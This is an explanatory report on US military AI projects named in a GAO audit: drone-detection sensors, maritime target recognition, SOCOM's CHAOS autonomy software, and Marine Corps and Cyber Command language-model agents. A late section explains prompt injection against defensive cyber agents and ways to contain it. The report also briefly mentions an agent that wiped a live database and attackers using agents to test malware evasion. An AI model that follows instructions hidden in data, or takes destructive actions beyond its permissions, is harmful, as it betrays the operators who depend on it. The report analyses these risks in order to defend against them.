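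GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, is the best official source on the program. The assessment places the XM30 in the fourth of five phases, in which both companies build prototypes for the Army to test. Officials told GAO that the program had verbal approval to start full development but had not formally done so because they were looking for ways to speed up the program. They expected a decision between April and June 2026. The program office described the postponement as a deliberate step to keep its options open.

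GAO puts the cost of the XM30's software at $212.3 million in 2025 dollars, or 13 percent of the total, which implies a total of about $1.6 billion for the prototyping effort. That total does not include building the fleet. GAO gives no separate figure for drone-spotting sensors and does not mention AI or drones in its two pages on the vehicle.

Those pages describe software delays that matter to anyone who wants to add AI to the vehicle. In January 2026 the software was only 26 to 50 percent of the way to meeting its current requirements. The government had given both companies a shared online environment for writing and testing code, but it unexpectedly became unavailable in the summer of 2025. The companies gained access to a replacement that October but kept working mostly in their own systems. GAO reported that software development was still behind and might not be finished in time for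 the tests.

The hardware looked further along. The Army had identified 16 technologies as critical, and only two were immature: a high-voltage battery and a combined starter motor and generator. GAO does not list the other 14, so the count doesn't show whether the AI sensors are mature. GAO also criticized the Army for identifying critical technologies so late in development, which can force a redesign. On the fast-track route that the XM30 has been using, 18 of the 40 programs that entered between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies.

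The prototypes arrived at about the time officials had promised. *Rheinmetall and GDLS deliver first XM30 prototypes to US Army* (Singsit, 2026) reported deliveries from both companies on September 2. Rheinmetall's vehicle was the first of eight, according to *American Rheinmetall* (CPM Defence Network, 2026). *Test Plans Change, Small Distinctions Emerge Between XM30 Bradley Replacement Prototypes* (Tegler, 2026) reported that by mid-October the Army had changed its test plans and had prototypes at Aberdeen Proving Ground, a test site in Maryland, and at Fort Hood in Texas. Soldiers were trying out the Lynx, according to *The Lynx XM30 is making its case* (Ceder, 2026). *AUSA 2026* (2026), from the trade publisher Shephard, reported that the Army's decision between the two companies was approaching.

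The drone-spotting sensors may well come later than the vehicle. The XM30 has an open, modular design with standard connections that let the Army add or replace parts, and officials plan to add capabilities after the first version. The Army is also developing additional XM30 software separately from the basic vehicle software. The AI could be part of that additional software, although GAO does not say so.

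### Recognizing targets from uncrewed vessels

RIA Novosti and Sputnik each describe the Navy's project in a single sentence that mentions automatic target recognition and uncrewed craft at sea, without identifying the craft or its sensors. RIA Novosti's Russian term can cover both boats and underwater vehicles. Software for the two would need different training data, because a boat can use cameras and radar while an underwater vehicle relies mainly on sonar.

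The Navy might use its recognition software on the Medium Unmanned Surface Vehicle, or MUSV. The Navy wants a family of autonomous vessels that it can equip for different missions, including hunting submarines, attacking targets and information operations. In its July assessment, GAO listed the MUSV as a future program with no main contractor yet. The program office told GAO that it was not developing software and would rely on commercial products, though it would consider adding government software later. If the recognition software is intended for the MUSV, the Navy would add it at that later stage. GAO's assessment also covers the Orca, a very large uncrewed submarine, which would need the sonar version.

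The Navy was still working out how to use such craft. In September 2026, it created the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center in Virginia for this purpose. Adm. Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, expected the center to bring "operational coherence" to the service's work with drones (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*).

The first difficulty for a small boat is that it sits low in the water. From a camera 3 meters above the water, the horizon is about 6 kilometers away. The top of a ship 20 meters tall can come into view at about 22 kilometers, but the camera then captures only the upper part of the ship for the software to analyze. In the camera from the XM30 example, a 6-meter speedboat seen from the side at 5 kilometers is about five pixels wide.

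The boat carrying the camera also moves, and if its bow rises by 5 degrees, the picture shifts by more than 300 pixels, about 70 times the width of that speedboat. A stabilized mount removes most of this motion, but waves can still hide a small target for seconds at a time. If the tracker drops lost objects too quickly, it will list the speedboat as a new contact after every large wave, but if it waits too long, it may attach the old label to a different boat.

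Waves also cause false alarms. They reflect radar pulses, and whitecaps and sun glare can look like small objects on camera. A radar detector that keeps its false-alarm rate steady will therefore miss more small boats in rough water.

Limited radio links are the main reason to run recognition software on board. Video needs roughly 5 million bits a second. If distance or jamming cuts the vessel's link to 10,000 bits a second, sending one second of video would take more than eight minutes, while a 20-kilobyte picture of a suspected target would take 16 seconds and a 200-byte text report a fraction of a second. Recognition software can select that picture and send it to an operator on shore or on another ship.

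The operator can then reject a false alarm but cannot notice a ship that the software missed, because no picture of it arrives. Delays are also a problem, because a ship traveling at 20 knots moves about 6 kilometers in ten minutes, so a reply that comes ten minutes late may refer to a place the ship has left. The vessel's designers therefore have to decide in advance what it should do while the link is down, such as keep following the ship, return to base or carry on with another task.

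Most ships are civilian, so real targets are rare at sea, as they are on land, and that rarity causes many false reports. International rules require ships of at least 300 gross tons on international voyages to carry a transmitter that broadcasts their identity, position and course. Software can compare the broadcast with the picture and flag a ship that identifies itself as a tanker but looks like a warship. But small fishing boats often carry no transmitter, and crews that have one can switch theirs off or send false data. A missing broadcast therefore justifies a closer look but is only weak evidence that a boat is hostile.

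The press accounts of GAO's list contain no trial results for the Navy's project, but some frank evidence on the technology comes from SOCOM. In September 2025, its program for autonomy and interoperability in unmanned systems, UxSAI, asked companies for software to detect and classify objects at sea. *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025), the problem statement from SOFWERX, an innovation hub that works with SOCOM, begins, "Computer vision rarely performs as intended". It lists missed detections and wrong classifications as the result, and also describes difficulties in getting training data, running the software on small onboard computers and sending updates by radio.

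The statement comes from a program that uses the technology and has no obvious motive for inventing the problem. But it includes no error rates, and a buyer asking for something better has reason to stress the faults of what it has. Companies submitted 100 proposals, according to SOFWERX's *Computer Vision Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems Assessment Event* (2025), and 12 of the companies presented their products to officials online that October. Online presentations can help a buyer narrow the field, but they can't show whether the software works in a rough sea.

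### What SOCOM has disclosed about CHAOS

UxSAI also runs CHAOS, short for Collaborative Heterogeneous Autonomy Operations Software. "Heterogeneous" means that the drones differ in kind and maker.

SOCOM has been interested in such software for several years. DEFTECH (2021), a North Carolina defense-technology office, published an invitation to an event on the needs of Naval Special Warfare, the command that includes the Navy SEALs. Naval Special Warfare wanted aircraft and vessels that could work together, but it lacked common standards for its mixed collection of drones. SOCOM official David Breede told Defense One (2022) that one intended use was to have an uncrewed aircraft react when a sensor on the ground detects something. SOCOM also wanted the same autonomy software to run on very different machines.

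The most detailed public description of CHAOS dates from August 2026, when SOCOM asked companies for software to add to it. The government owns the CHAOS "baseline", the core that other products have to fit into, according to the notice in Soldier Systems' *SOFWERX*. SOCOM wanted "mission autonomy" software, which plans and coordinates what a group of drones does. Press accounts describe this as much of what CHAOS itself does, so an important part of the system was apparently still missing or needed replacing.

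Officials gave two reasons for the request. Companies often sell a drone, its control system and its autonomy software as one closed package, so the buyer depends on that company for every change. These packages are also vulnerable when an enemy jams communications. SOCOM therefore wanted drones to coordinate directly with one another, take on new tasks during a mission and plan locally "without real-world communications or centralized command constraints".

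In context, the last phrase probably refers to a central control station, which jamming could cut off, rather than to all human control. The notice does not mention weapons. It also does not specify the algorithms, the types of drone involved, or how much the drones may change without a human operator's approval.

### How drones from different makers can share work

Systems of this kind usually start with a common message format. Without one, engineers connecting ten types of drone would need 45 translators, one for each pair. With a shared format, they need ten adapters, one for each type, and an eleventh type requires one more adapter instead of ten more translators. The format has to specify many details, such as whether a height is measured from sea level or from the ground. Confusing the two could make an aircraft fly into a hill even if every drone's own software worked perfectly.

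An operator then gives the group a mission, and software divides it into tasks. One common way to assign the tasks is an auction. For example, the software on each drone estimates how many minutes it would be before the drone could begin each task, and sends the estimate to the other drones as a bid.

| Task | Air drone A | Air drone B | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect an unknown ship | 4 | 6 | 15 |
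| Search an inlet | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| Relay radio messages | 14 | 13 | 10 |

The simplest auction accepts the lowest remaining bid each time. Drone A gets the ship (4 minutes), the boat gets the relay (10) and drone B is left with the inlet (12), for a total of 26 minutes. Sending A to the inlet and B to the ship instead would reduce the total to 21. With three drones and three tasks, a computer can compare all six possible plans. With ten of each there are more than 3.6 million, so larger groups need more efficient methods or a plan that is good enough but may not be the best.

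If a drone drops out, the rest can hold a new auction for its task. SOCOM's request for "dynamic re-tasking" probably means something similar. But a drone goes silent whether it has crashed or its radio is jammed. If the others reassign its search of the inlet, two drones may end up searching it, but if they wait, perhaps none will. Searching an inlet twice only wastes fuel and time, but two drones independently attacking the same target would be a more serious mistake.

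Drones can share detections as well as tasks. Suppose drone A and the boat each report a ship, at positions 150 meters apart, and one report is 15 seconds older than the other. They may have found two ships, or one ship moving at 20 knots. To decide, the software needs the time and estimated error of each report.

The same report can reach the boat by more than one route. For example, drone A may report a target to both the boat and drone B, which then passes the report on to the boat. Software that counted these as two independent sightings would assign the target far too much confidence, as it would if it counted repeated looks from one camera as independent. Labeling each report with its origin lets the software discard copies, provided every maker's drones keep the label intact.

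A shared system also spreads faults. A captured drone could send false detections to the rest, and an error in the common software could affect every type of drone at once. Jamming would hurt a group less than it would hurt a single remotely controlled drone, but the group's members still have to exchange messages. If jamming blocks those messages, each drone can rely only on its last instructions and its own sensors.

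### Who is building CHAOS, and how far it had got

Sputnik says CHAOS coordinates target recognition as well as autonomous work. The request for computer vision partly supports this, because it came from the same program and covered all of SOCOM's unmanned systems. But the drones could just as well run separate recognition software and use CHAOS only to pass on the results.

SOCOM's program executive office for digital applications is responsible for CHAOS. Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, is probably involved. It has an $86 million contract with SOCOM, according to DefenseScoop's *SOCOM awards Anduril $86M contract for autonomy software integration*. ASDNews' *Special Operations Command Selects Anduril* (2025) says the company will help SOCOM build the means to integrate, test and deploy both government-owned and commercial autonomy software on its robots. That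 description fits CHAOS, but a direct link is an inference. Anduril also has its own platform for commanding teams of different autonomous systems, so SOCOM has a practical reason to keep ownership of the core software and the ability to change it.

SOCOM keeps adding to its mix of machines, and each new maker increases the need for a common interface. Naval News' *U.S. Special Operations Forces Tap Sea Machines for Vessel Autonomy Kits* (2026) reported that Sea Machines won a five-year contract in September 2026 to supply special operations forces with "drop-in" autonomy and command kits for vessels.

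Shephard's *US military seeks common controllers for drones and robotic systems* describes efforts by the Air Force, Army, Marine Corps and SOCOM to control different uncrewed systems in the same way. A common controller would spare an operator from carrying and learning a separate device for each drone, but it would not by itself allow the drones to divide up work when the operator is out of contact.

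A separate Navy project has the same acronym. *NIWC Atlantic Works on CHAOS* (Bullinger, 2025) describes the Coordinated Hardware Agnostic Operating System, which a Navy engineering center in South Carolina uses to let small quadcopter drones and robotic dogs coordinate tasks. Its aims are similar, but its trials are not evidence about SOCOM's software.

Breede, by then SOCOM's deputy director of acquisition, said in May 2026 that he would like faster progress in putting the same autonomous behaviors on different platforms, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Collaborative autonomy’ development not moving fast enough for SOCOM* (2026). Companies had until early September to respond to the August notice. After several rounds of assessment, SOCOM planned to make its final choice of products to develop further in December, according to DefenseScoop's *SOCOM planning to test new mission autonomy software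 for unmanned systems program*. Even on that schedule, the chosen software would still be in development at the start of 2027.

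## What are the Marine Corps and Cyber Command building with AI agents?

The Marine Corps and Cyber Command projects use AI agents to gather information and help people decide what to do with it. The agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers put a program around the model and give the model a list of tools, such as a database search or a calculator. When the model writes a request for a tool in an agreed format, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model then writes another request or a final answer. The program stops when it gets a final answer or reaches a limit on time or steps.

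A battalion commander might ask whether a company of 150 Marines has enough water for the next 48 hours, at 6 liters per person per day.

| Stage | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve data | The model requests the company's latest supply report, and the program finds it | 1,400 liters in stock |
| Call a tool | The calculator multiplies 150 × 6 × 2 | 1,800 liters needed, so 400 are missing |
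| Check | The model requests the time of the report | The report is 18 hours old, and the company has since drunk about 675 liters |
| Repeat | The calculator runs again with 725 liters in stock | 1,075 liters are missing |

The check raises the calculated shortage from 400 to 1,075 liters. However, the model might not request the time of the report. Developers can include this step in the model's written instructions, but it's safer to have the surrounding program attach the time to every report.

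An agent's tools determine how much harm its mistakes can do. An agent that can only read supply records may mislead the commander. If it can also order deliveries, it may send a truck down a road under fire before anyone has read its answer.

### What changes when agents share a task

Developers can also divide a job among several agents. One agent, often called the orchestrator, splits the goal into parts and assigns them to other agents, which have their own instructions and tools. In the battalion, one agent might look up supplies, another enemy positions and a third the state of the roads. If each search takes 40 seconds, running all three at once takes 40 seconds instead of two minutes. Each agent also needs access only to the records for its own search.

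GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report on hacking and defense, describes a June 2026 case in which attackers already worked this way, using several agents to test whether malicious code could get past security products. The agents collected new techniques from published research, ran attacks in test environments and reported the results. The US Army is planning similar teams for defense. Its cyber command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for separate jobs, such as data engineer and host analyst, DefenseScoop reported. By October the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). These teams, which defend networks, are normally made up of people. The agent version was a plan at that point, still some way from a working team.

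Information can be lost each time one agent passes its output to another. The supply agent may report "725 liters, if each Marine drinks 6 liters a day", and the orchestrator may shorten this to "725 liters". In hot weather, the missing condition could matter more than the number. Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

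### Agents for Marines who are cut off

The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents for battalions and smaller units, according to RIA Novosti. The agents are meant to help in fast-moving combat, when a unit is short of resources and has no link to its command. RIA Novosti doesn't name the language model or the maker, and it doesn't list the decisions the agents would help with.

A battalion usually gets much of its intelligence and planning support from higher headquarters. When it loses contact with headquarters, its own small staff has to do more work with less information. An opponent with strong jamming equipment could cause this. American forces rarely had to worry about it for two decades because their opponents in the Middle East could not disrupt critical communications, according to a Defense One article on the Marine Corps' preparations.

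The agents would therefore have to run on computers that the unit carries. Maj. Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said in DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps’ inaugural agentic and genAI workshop spotlighted need for training* (2026) that AI at the front can keep decisions local when connections fail, but that size, weight, power, cooling and heat limit it. He said forward systems often run smaller, less capable models.

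Memory is one reason. With common compression, a model takes up roughly half a byte for each of its adjustable numbers. A model with 8 billion of these numbers needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and runs on a good laptop, whereas one with a trillion needs about 500 gigabytes and a rack of specialized processors. Power is as much of a problem as memory. A computer that draws 500 watts empties a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in four hours, and a generator makes noise and heat that an enemy can detect.

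So a unit would probably have the weakest model when it most needed help. The Marine Corps could use a large model while the link works and a small one when it fails. Developers would then have to test both, and Marines would need to know which one produced the answer on their screen.

Even an excellent model can't replace missing observations. If the last report on an enemy company is six hours old and the company can walk 4 kilometers an hour, it may be anywhere within 24 kilometers of its reported position, an area of about 1,800 square kilometers. The model can estimate likely locations from the terrain, but marking one with a dot as if it were certain would be worse than drawing a large circle labeled with the report's age.

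The project resembles work under Project Dynamis, the Marine Corps' main effort to modernize command and control with AI. According to the U.S. Marine Corps, during the Ivy Sting exercise with the Army's 4th Infantry Division, the Dynamis team worked on letting lower-level units use data from Maven when communications were poor or blocked. The agent network may belong to the same effort, although Dynamis does not appear in either Russian account.

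Clark also described a shortage of trained people. In March 2026 the Marine Corps held its first workshop on generative and agentic AI, with 350 participants from across the department and 102 companies, and attendees repeatedly asked for training. At the Expeditionary Warfare School, a Marine Corps course for officers, no faculty member had deep expertise in AI development and there was no money for a commercial product. The Marine Corps Association's *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction* describes how the faculty designed a voluntary elective in which students built agents. Students probably learn a lot this way about where agents go wrong, but it's a poor way to supply a battalion with software, because someone has to maintain each agent after its author moves to another post.

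### Do the agents advise or decide?

RIA Novosti says the agents help people decide, while Sputnik says the Marine Corps uses AI to make tactical decisions without orders from above. GAO's report mentions "agentic AI" only briefly, in terms consistent with either account.

Other evidence favors RIA Novosti's account. Eisner, who reported on the audit a month before the Russian agencies did, wrote that the tools on GAO's list "improve tactical decision making", among other tasks, which people usually say of an aid to a decision-maker. Kolinichenko wrote even more plainly that the network helps commanders, but that version retells RIA Novosti's and so adds no independent support. Sputnik's sentence is ambiguous. Its subject is the Marine Corps, so it can mean that Marines make the decisions with the help of AI. The likeliest reading of all four accounts is that the agents advise Marines, who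 make the decisions, though none of the accounts quotes GAO's description of the project in full.

If Marines make the decisions, a bad suggestion from the software does harm only when an officer accepts it, and that officer is responsible for the order. If the software issued orders itself, its errors would take effect immediately, and there might be nobody to notice them or be held responsible.

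In combat, an advisory system can in effect make the decision, because a commander with two minutes, an exhausted staff and no other source of information may approve whatever appears on the screen. The West Point cadets accepted about 8 percent of an algorithm's wrong advice, even though they had time to form their own view first. An advisory system leaves more of the decision to the commander if it shows several options, with the reports behind each one and how old those reports are.

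### One interface for cyber operations

Cyber Command defends the US military's networks and carries out operations in foreign ones. Its commander, Rudd, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that every combatant command's plan depends on leaders being able to communicate orders and share data securely. According to RIA Novosti, the command and Johns Hopkins University are developing a system of AI agents that brings data from different sources into one interface built on a large language model. The account doesn't specify which part of the university is involved, but the most likely candidate is its Applied Physics Laboratory, which does a lot of defense research.

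An analyst investigating a suspicious login may have to search records of logins, network traffic and known hacking tools, each in a different program with its own query language. With a shared interface, the analyst could ask in plain English which other computers the same account had used that week. Agents would turn the question into a query for each source and combine the answers.

Combining them is difficult. One database may list a computer by name and another by a network address that changes every few days. One log may use Maryland time and another universal time, which is five hours ahead in winter. If the software mixes the two, a stolen file can seem to have left the network before the intruder arrived. The model's summary would read just as smoothly with this error, so the analyst needs a way to open the original records.

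The Army already uses a similar system for defense. The system combines NimbusAI, which runs sequences of tasks, with GuardianGPT, a conversational interface, to turn raw network data into briefings for commanders. *Speed as a Weapon*, an article from the military's own media service, DVIDS, quotes a user who thinks the system allows one analyst "to act as many".

Cyber Command got its first dedicated AI funding in 2026, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). It is trying out commercial models and building a way to switch between them, possibly including models from outside the United States. Being able to switch would make it less dependent on any one company and on the limits some companies set on military use. But instructions and checks that work with one model may fail with another, so the command would need to retest its agents after each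 switch.

RIA Novosti's phrase "cyber operations" covers both attack and defense, and Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's first AI officer, was responsible for introducing AI into both. Ronzelle Green, who came from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, took over the job in September 2026 (Graham, 2026, *NGA official takes top AI job at Cyber Command*). A month later, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) described documents that show the military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. Those documents concern an Army effort, so they don't establish that the Johns Hopkins system will be used for attacks.

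How much freedom the agents can safely have depends heavily on their purpose. An agent that searches the military's own records can miss an intruder, which is serious, but an analyst can run the search again. An operation in a foreign network may do harm that can't be undone, by disrupting bystanders who depend on the same equipment or revealing to the other side that Americans had access.

### How much time do agents save?

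Officials and companies mostly talk about speed. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds". The Pentagon added that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) also quotes Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, who said he had seen such systems compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. At Cyber Command, Executive Director Morgan Adamski said that generative AI had significantly reduced the time it takes to analyze network traffic, according to Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command integrates generative AI for enhanced cybersecurity operations*.

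The speakers know the systems well but also have reasons to want them to succeed. None of their statements compares staffs with and without agents on the same task or counts each group's mistakes. The statements make a gain in speed plausible but don't show how large it is.

The technology office at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had a language model summarize meetings and then tried to sort the information into templates for the people who needed it. This "turned out to be much harder than we initially thought", an official told AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. The presenters at the daily crisis meeting changed every time, and one fixed set of instructions did not reliably produce good summaries. Models have improved a great deal since such early trials, but even a better model can't identify the next day's presenters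 unless someone records their names where an agent can find them.

Agents may help more with questions that staffs tend to neglect. Maj. Gabrielle Nesburg, an Army officer at Carnegie Mellon University, built a prototype that uses agents to plan cyber intelligence collection. Its premise is that organizations gather too much data without making sure it is the right data. An agent that flags a missing report early could be more useful than one that summarizes existing reports faster.

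Any measure of how quickly agents produce a plan should include the time people spend checking it. Suppose a staff needs 60 minutes to write a plan, and agents draft one in a minute. Officers then spend 20 minutes checking the draft, and 30 percent of drafts are so flawed that the staff has to start over. The average time is 1 + 20 + 0.3 × 60, or 39 minutes. That is a useful saving of about a third, but someone who saw only a demonstration of the one-minute draft would expect to save 98 percent. Officers who skipped the check would save that much time, but they would act on a seriously flawed plan 30 percent of the time.

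Wargames that compare staffs would provide better evidence. Policy proposals republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) recommend that Congress direct the CDAO to run such wargames repeatedly, giving differently organized staffs the same threat scenarios, with annual reports to Congress. For the Marine Corps project, the most informative wargame would cut the radio link halfway through.

### Invented facts

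A language model produces likely text, which may be false. If a company's supply report is missing, the model may make up a plausible quantity instead of flagging the gap. Developers call this hallucination. It is a bigger problem for an agent than for a chatbot in one respect, because the agent may base its next ten steps on the invented number.

Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that some of these errors are unavoidable. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, the short piece of text it produces at each step, whether the question is easy or hard. If a task needs more computation than the whole answer allows, the model can't have worked out the result. For example, there are about 479 million possible orders for visiting 12 supply points, far more than a model could compare in a one-page answer.

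Sikka's reasoning is sound for a model that works without tools and does only a short calculation. But the model may have learned a shortcut, it can write out a much longer calculation, and an agent can pass the job to an ordinary route-planning program. The argument is therefore a good reason to give agents proper tools for exact work. It is little help in predicting how often they will make mistakes in routine staff work, where most questions need far less computation.

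The main safeguard against invented facts is to tie each statement to a record. The program around the agent can reject any number that doesn't appear in the report the agent cites, and can return "no data" when a search finds nothing. These checks won't catch a real number that the model attaches to the wrong company, so a person still has to check the facts that would change the decision.

### Errors that build up

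Small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and any uncorrected error spoils the result, the chance of a correct result after *n* steps is 0.98 to the power of *n*. The table also shows this chance when a check corrects some of the errors at each step.

| Steps | No checks | Checks correct 40% of errors | Checks correct 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
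| 5 | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 20 | 67% | 79% | 92% |
| 50 | 36% | 55% | 82% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that errors are independent and that every error matters, so they overstate the danger for tasks in which a later step exposes an earlier mistake. They still show how much the quality of the check matters. A second agent that runs on the same model may be closer to the 40 percent column, because it is likely to miss the same errors as the first. A calculator or a different source of data is a better check when one is available. It also helps to divide the work into shorter tasks and have a person review the results before the next one begins.

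An agent can't tell that it is going wrong unless developers build in checks. Pashkov mentioned a company whose agent wiped a live database. He thinks the danger is a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". Preventing this calls for limits on an agent's tools, a record of each step and a named person responsible for the result.

### Instructions hidden in data

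An agent's model receives its instructions and the material it retrieves as one stream of text. Developers can mark which part is which, but the model may still follow an instruction that someone has placed in a document, email or web page. This is usually called prompt injection. It particularly concerns Cyber Command because intruders write part of the data its agents have to read. A Marine unit could face the same problem with captured or intercepted messages.

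The Army's Project Griffin is meant to build agents that take in data from network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically. An Army official warned that deploying many agents would make the Army less secure if the agents were easy to attack, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). An enemy who gains control of a defensive agent also gains whatever access the Army gave it.

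Limiting what each agent can do is more dependable than filtering out suspicious text, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until something gets through. One agent can read untrusted material without having any tools, and pass on only fixed fields such as a time and an address. A second agent, which never sees the original text, can then act on those fields. False entries can still mislead the second agent, but an attacker can no longer give it instructions by hiding them in the text.

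Human approval is the last safeguard, and it takes a lot of staff time. If agents propose 1,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to judge each, the reviews take more than 33 hours, or the full shifts of over four people. Reviewers with that workload would soon stop reading closely. A command can instead let agents take steps that are easy to reverse, such as isolating one office computer, and require approval for anything that affects a headquarters or a foreign network. Which actions need approval will change as the agents change. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that the command was constantly refining its human oversight of AI (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

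The number of agents may become a problem. An intelligence security official told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were starting to deploy agents and that people were enthusiastic about building their own. The official called tracking each agent's performance a major challenge and thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

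## What do the other five projects do?

The five remaining components are the Space Force, the Air Force, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). Press accounts of GAO's appendix clearly describe only one of their projects, the Space Force's search for threats in orbit.

The image search in RIA Novosti's story and the counter-camouflage project in the photo caption of Eisner's story have no confirmed owner. Depending on who owns them and whether they overlap, one to three of the five components have a project that no press account describes.

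### How software searches satellite images

Suppose analysts want to find tanks in an area the size of South Korea, about 100,000 square kilometers. If each pixel covers a 50-centimeter square of ground, the images contain 400 billion pixels, and a tank takes up about 14 by 7 of them. An analyst spending five seconds on each square kilometer would take 139 hours to search the whole area.

The software first cuts the images into tiles, for example 1,000 pixels wide. Neighboring tiles overlap by 100 pixels so that a tank on the edge of one appears whole in the next. This gives about 494,000 tiles, which a processor handling 50 a second finishes in under three hours. A neural network marks possible tanks in each tile. The software then merges duplicates from overlapping tiles, converts pixel positions into map coordinates, and puts the candidates in a queue for analysts, usually with the highest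 scores first.

The analysts' time is now the main limit. If the network raises one false alarm per 100 tiles, they have to check more than 4,900 false candidates, which takes 41 hours at 30 seconds each. At one false alarm per 1,000 tiles, checking them takes about four hours. Cutting false alarms to a tenth therefore saves 37 hours, while a processor ten times as fast saves less than three.

Random spot checks are a poor way to find tanks that never reach the queue. If the network missed 20 tanks, a random sample of 5,000 tiles would contain only 0.2 of them on average. A better check is to search a few likely places by hand, such as barracks and rail yards, and compare the results with the software's.

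Software can also look for changes at a known site. If a base usually has 40 trucks and now has 70, a network that finds 80 percent of them will count 32 and then 56. Both counts are too low, but the increase is obvious. The method fails when the error rate changes. If snow means the network finds only 30 percent of the trucks, it will count 12 of the usual 40, and it will look as if most of them have left.

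### Maven

Maven is the best-documented system of this kind. The Pentagon started it in April 2017 because drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In 2023 the NGA took over the part that analyzes images and video. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, shows the detections on a map with other data. The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, formerly the CDAO, supports that system, according to an announcement in Soldier Systems Daily (2026).

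In May 2025 Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, said that Maven had more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as in January. They used it through more than 35 software tools belonging to the military services and combatant commands. That month the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract to almost $1.3 billion through 2029. The number of users has probably grown since, but 20,000 is the last firm figure. The Marine Corps is working on getting Maven data to small units with poor connections, which would extend Maven's use further.

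The users now include people who plan strikes. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that this kind of software had helped find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Moore said a person checked the results at each step. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, and around 30 percent in snow. Image recognition has improved a lot since, so these figures are a poor guide to Maven's accuracy today. But the drop in snow is the same kind of failure that Shaya found in networks used on unfamiliar ground.

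GAO mentions Maven only to explain what a use case is. Maven is an obvious candidate for the NGA's entry in GAO's list, but the entry could be a different project because the NGA has other sources of image analysis. In a separate review of commercial space data, GAO found that the NGA bought commercial analytic products from fiscal year 2021 through 2025.

### How to recognize a weapon disguised as debris

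Neither RIA Novosti nor Sputnik describes how the Space Force's AI would tell a weapon from debris, but an object's path and brightness are two well-known clues.

An object without an engine follows a predictable path. Radars and telescopes measure its position several times, and software fits an orbit to the measurements and calculates where the object should be next. If it turns up somewhere else, something has pushed it. When a push changes the object's speed along its path by Δ*v*, its distance from the predicted position after a time *t* is roughly

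distance = 3 × Δ*v* × *t*.

A satellite 500 kilometers up travels at about 7.6 kilometers a second. If that speed changes by 10 centimeters a second, the satellite will be about 26 kilometers from its predicted position a day later. A forward push makes the satellite fall behind because it rises into a higher orbit that takes longer to complete.

Debris also strays from its predicted path. The thin air at that height slows it down, and does so more when the Sun is active. Sunlight pushes lightweight scraps such as torn foil, and a leak may push an old fuel tank off course. But air resistance can only lower an orbit, so a supposed piece of debris that climbs steadily is much more suspicious than one that sinks.

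Brightness helps because most objects appear only as dots, even through a good telescope. A dead rocket stage usually tumbles and flashes at regular intervals as its sides catch the sunlight. A working satellite normally holds steady, so its brightness changes slowly. If an object listed as debris stops flashing, it may be controlling its own movement, although tumbling can also slow down naturally.

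A case from 2014 shows what these clues can and cannot reveal. Trackers at first listed an object launched with three Russian military communications satellites as debris. It then changed its orbit repeatedly, and in November it approached the rocket stage that had carried it into space. These movements proved that it was a working satellite, later known as Kosmos-2499, but not that it was a weapon, because a satellite built to inspect or repair others would also have to approach them.

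The purpose of an undisguised satellite can also be uncertain. Harper (2026) reported in *Space Force chief* that intelligence officials were drawing lessons from recent Russian satellite maneuvers near a commercial satellite. Gen. Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, suggested that the incident strengthened the case for being able to defend American satellites.

### Why there is so little to train on

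A network can learn to recognize tanks from thousands of labeled pictures, but there are hardly any confirmed examples of disguised weapons in orbit. Few such weapons are likely to exist, their owners don't admit to them, and a government that identifies one may keep the evidence secret. Suspicious objects are also hard to inspect, so one may stay in orbit for decades without anyone learning what it was.

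Developers can solve part of the problem. Ordinary satellites maneuver often, and many operators know exactly when theirs did, so developers have plenty of data for training software to recognize a maneuver. Software can also learn how debris normally behaves and flag departures from that. Neither method trains it to recognize a weapon. Developers could simulate attacks, but the simulations would depend on their guesses about an opponent's design, and Rainey and colleagues found that networks trained on simulated radar images can do very badly on real ones.

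The lack of examples also makes the software hard to test. If the Space Force knew of three disguised weapons and its software had flagged all of them, that would be weak evidence that the software would catch the next one, because software that catches only 37 percent of such weapons has a 5 percent chance of catching all three.

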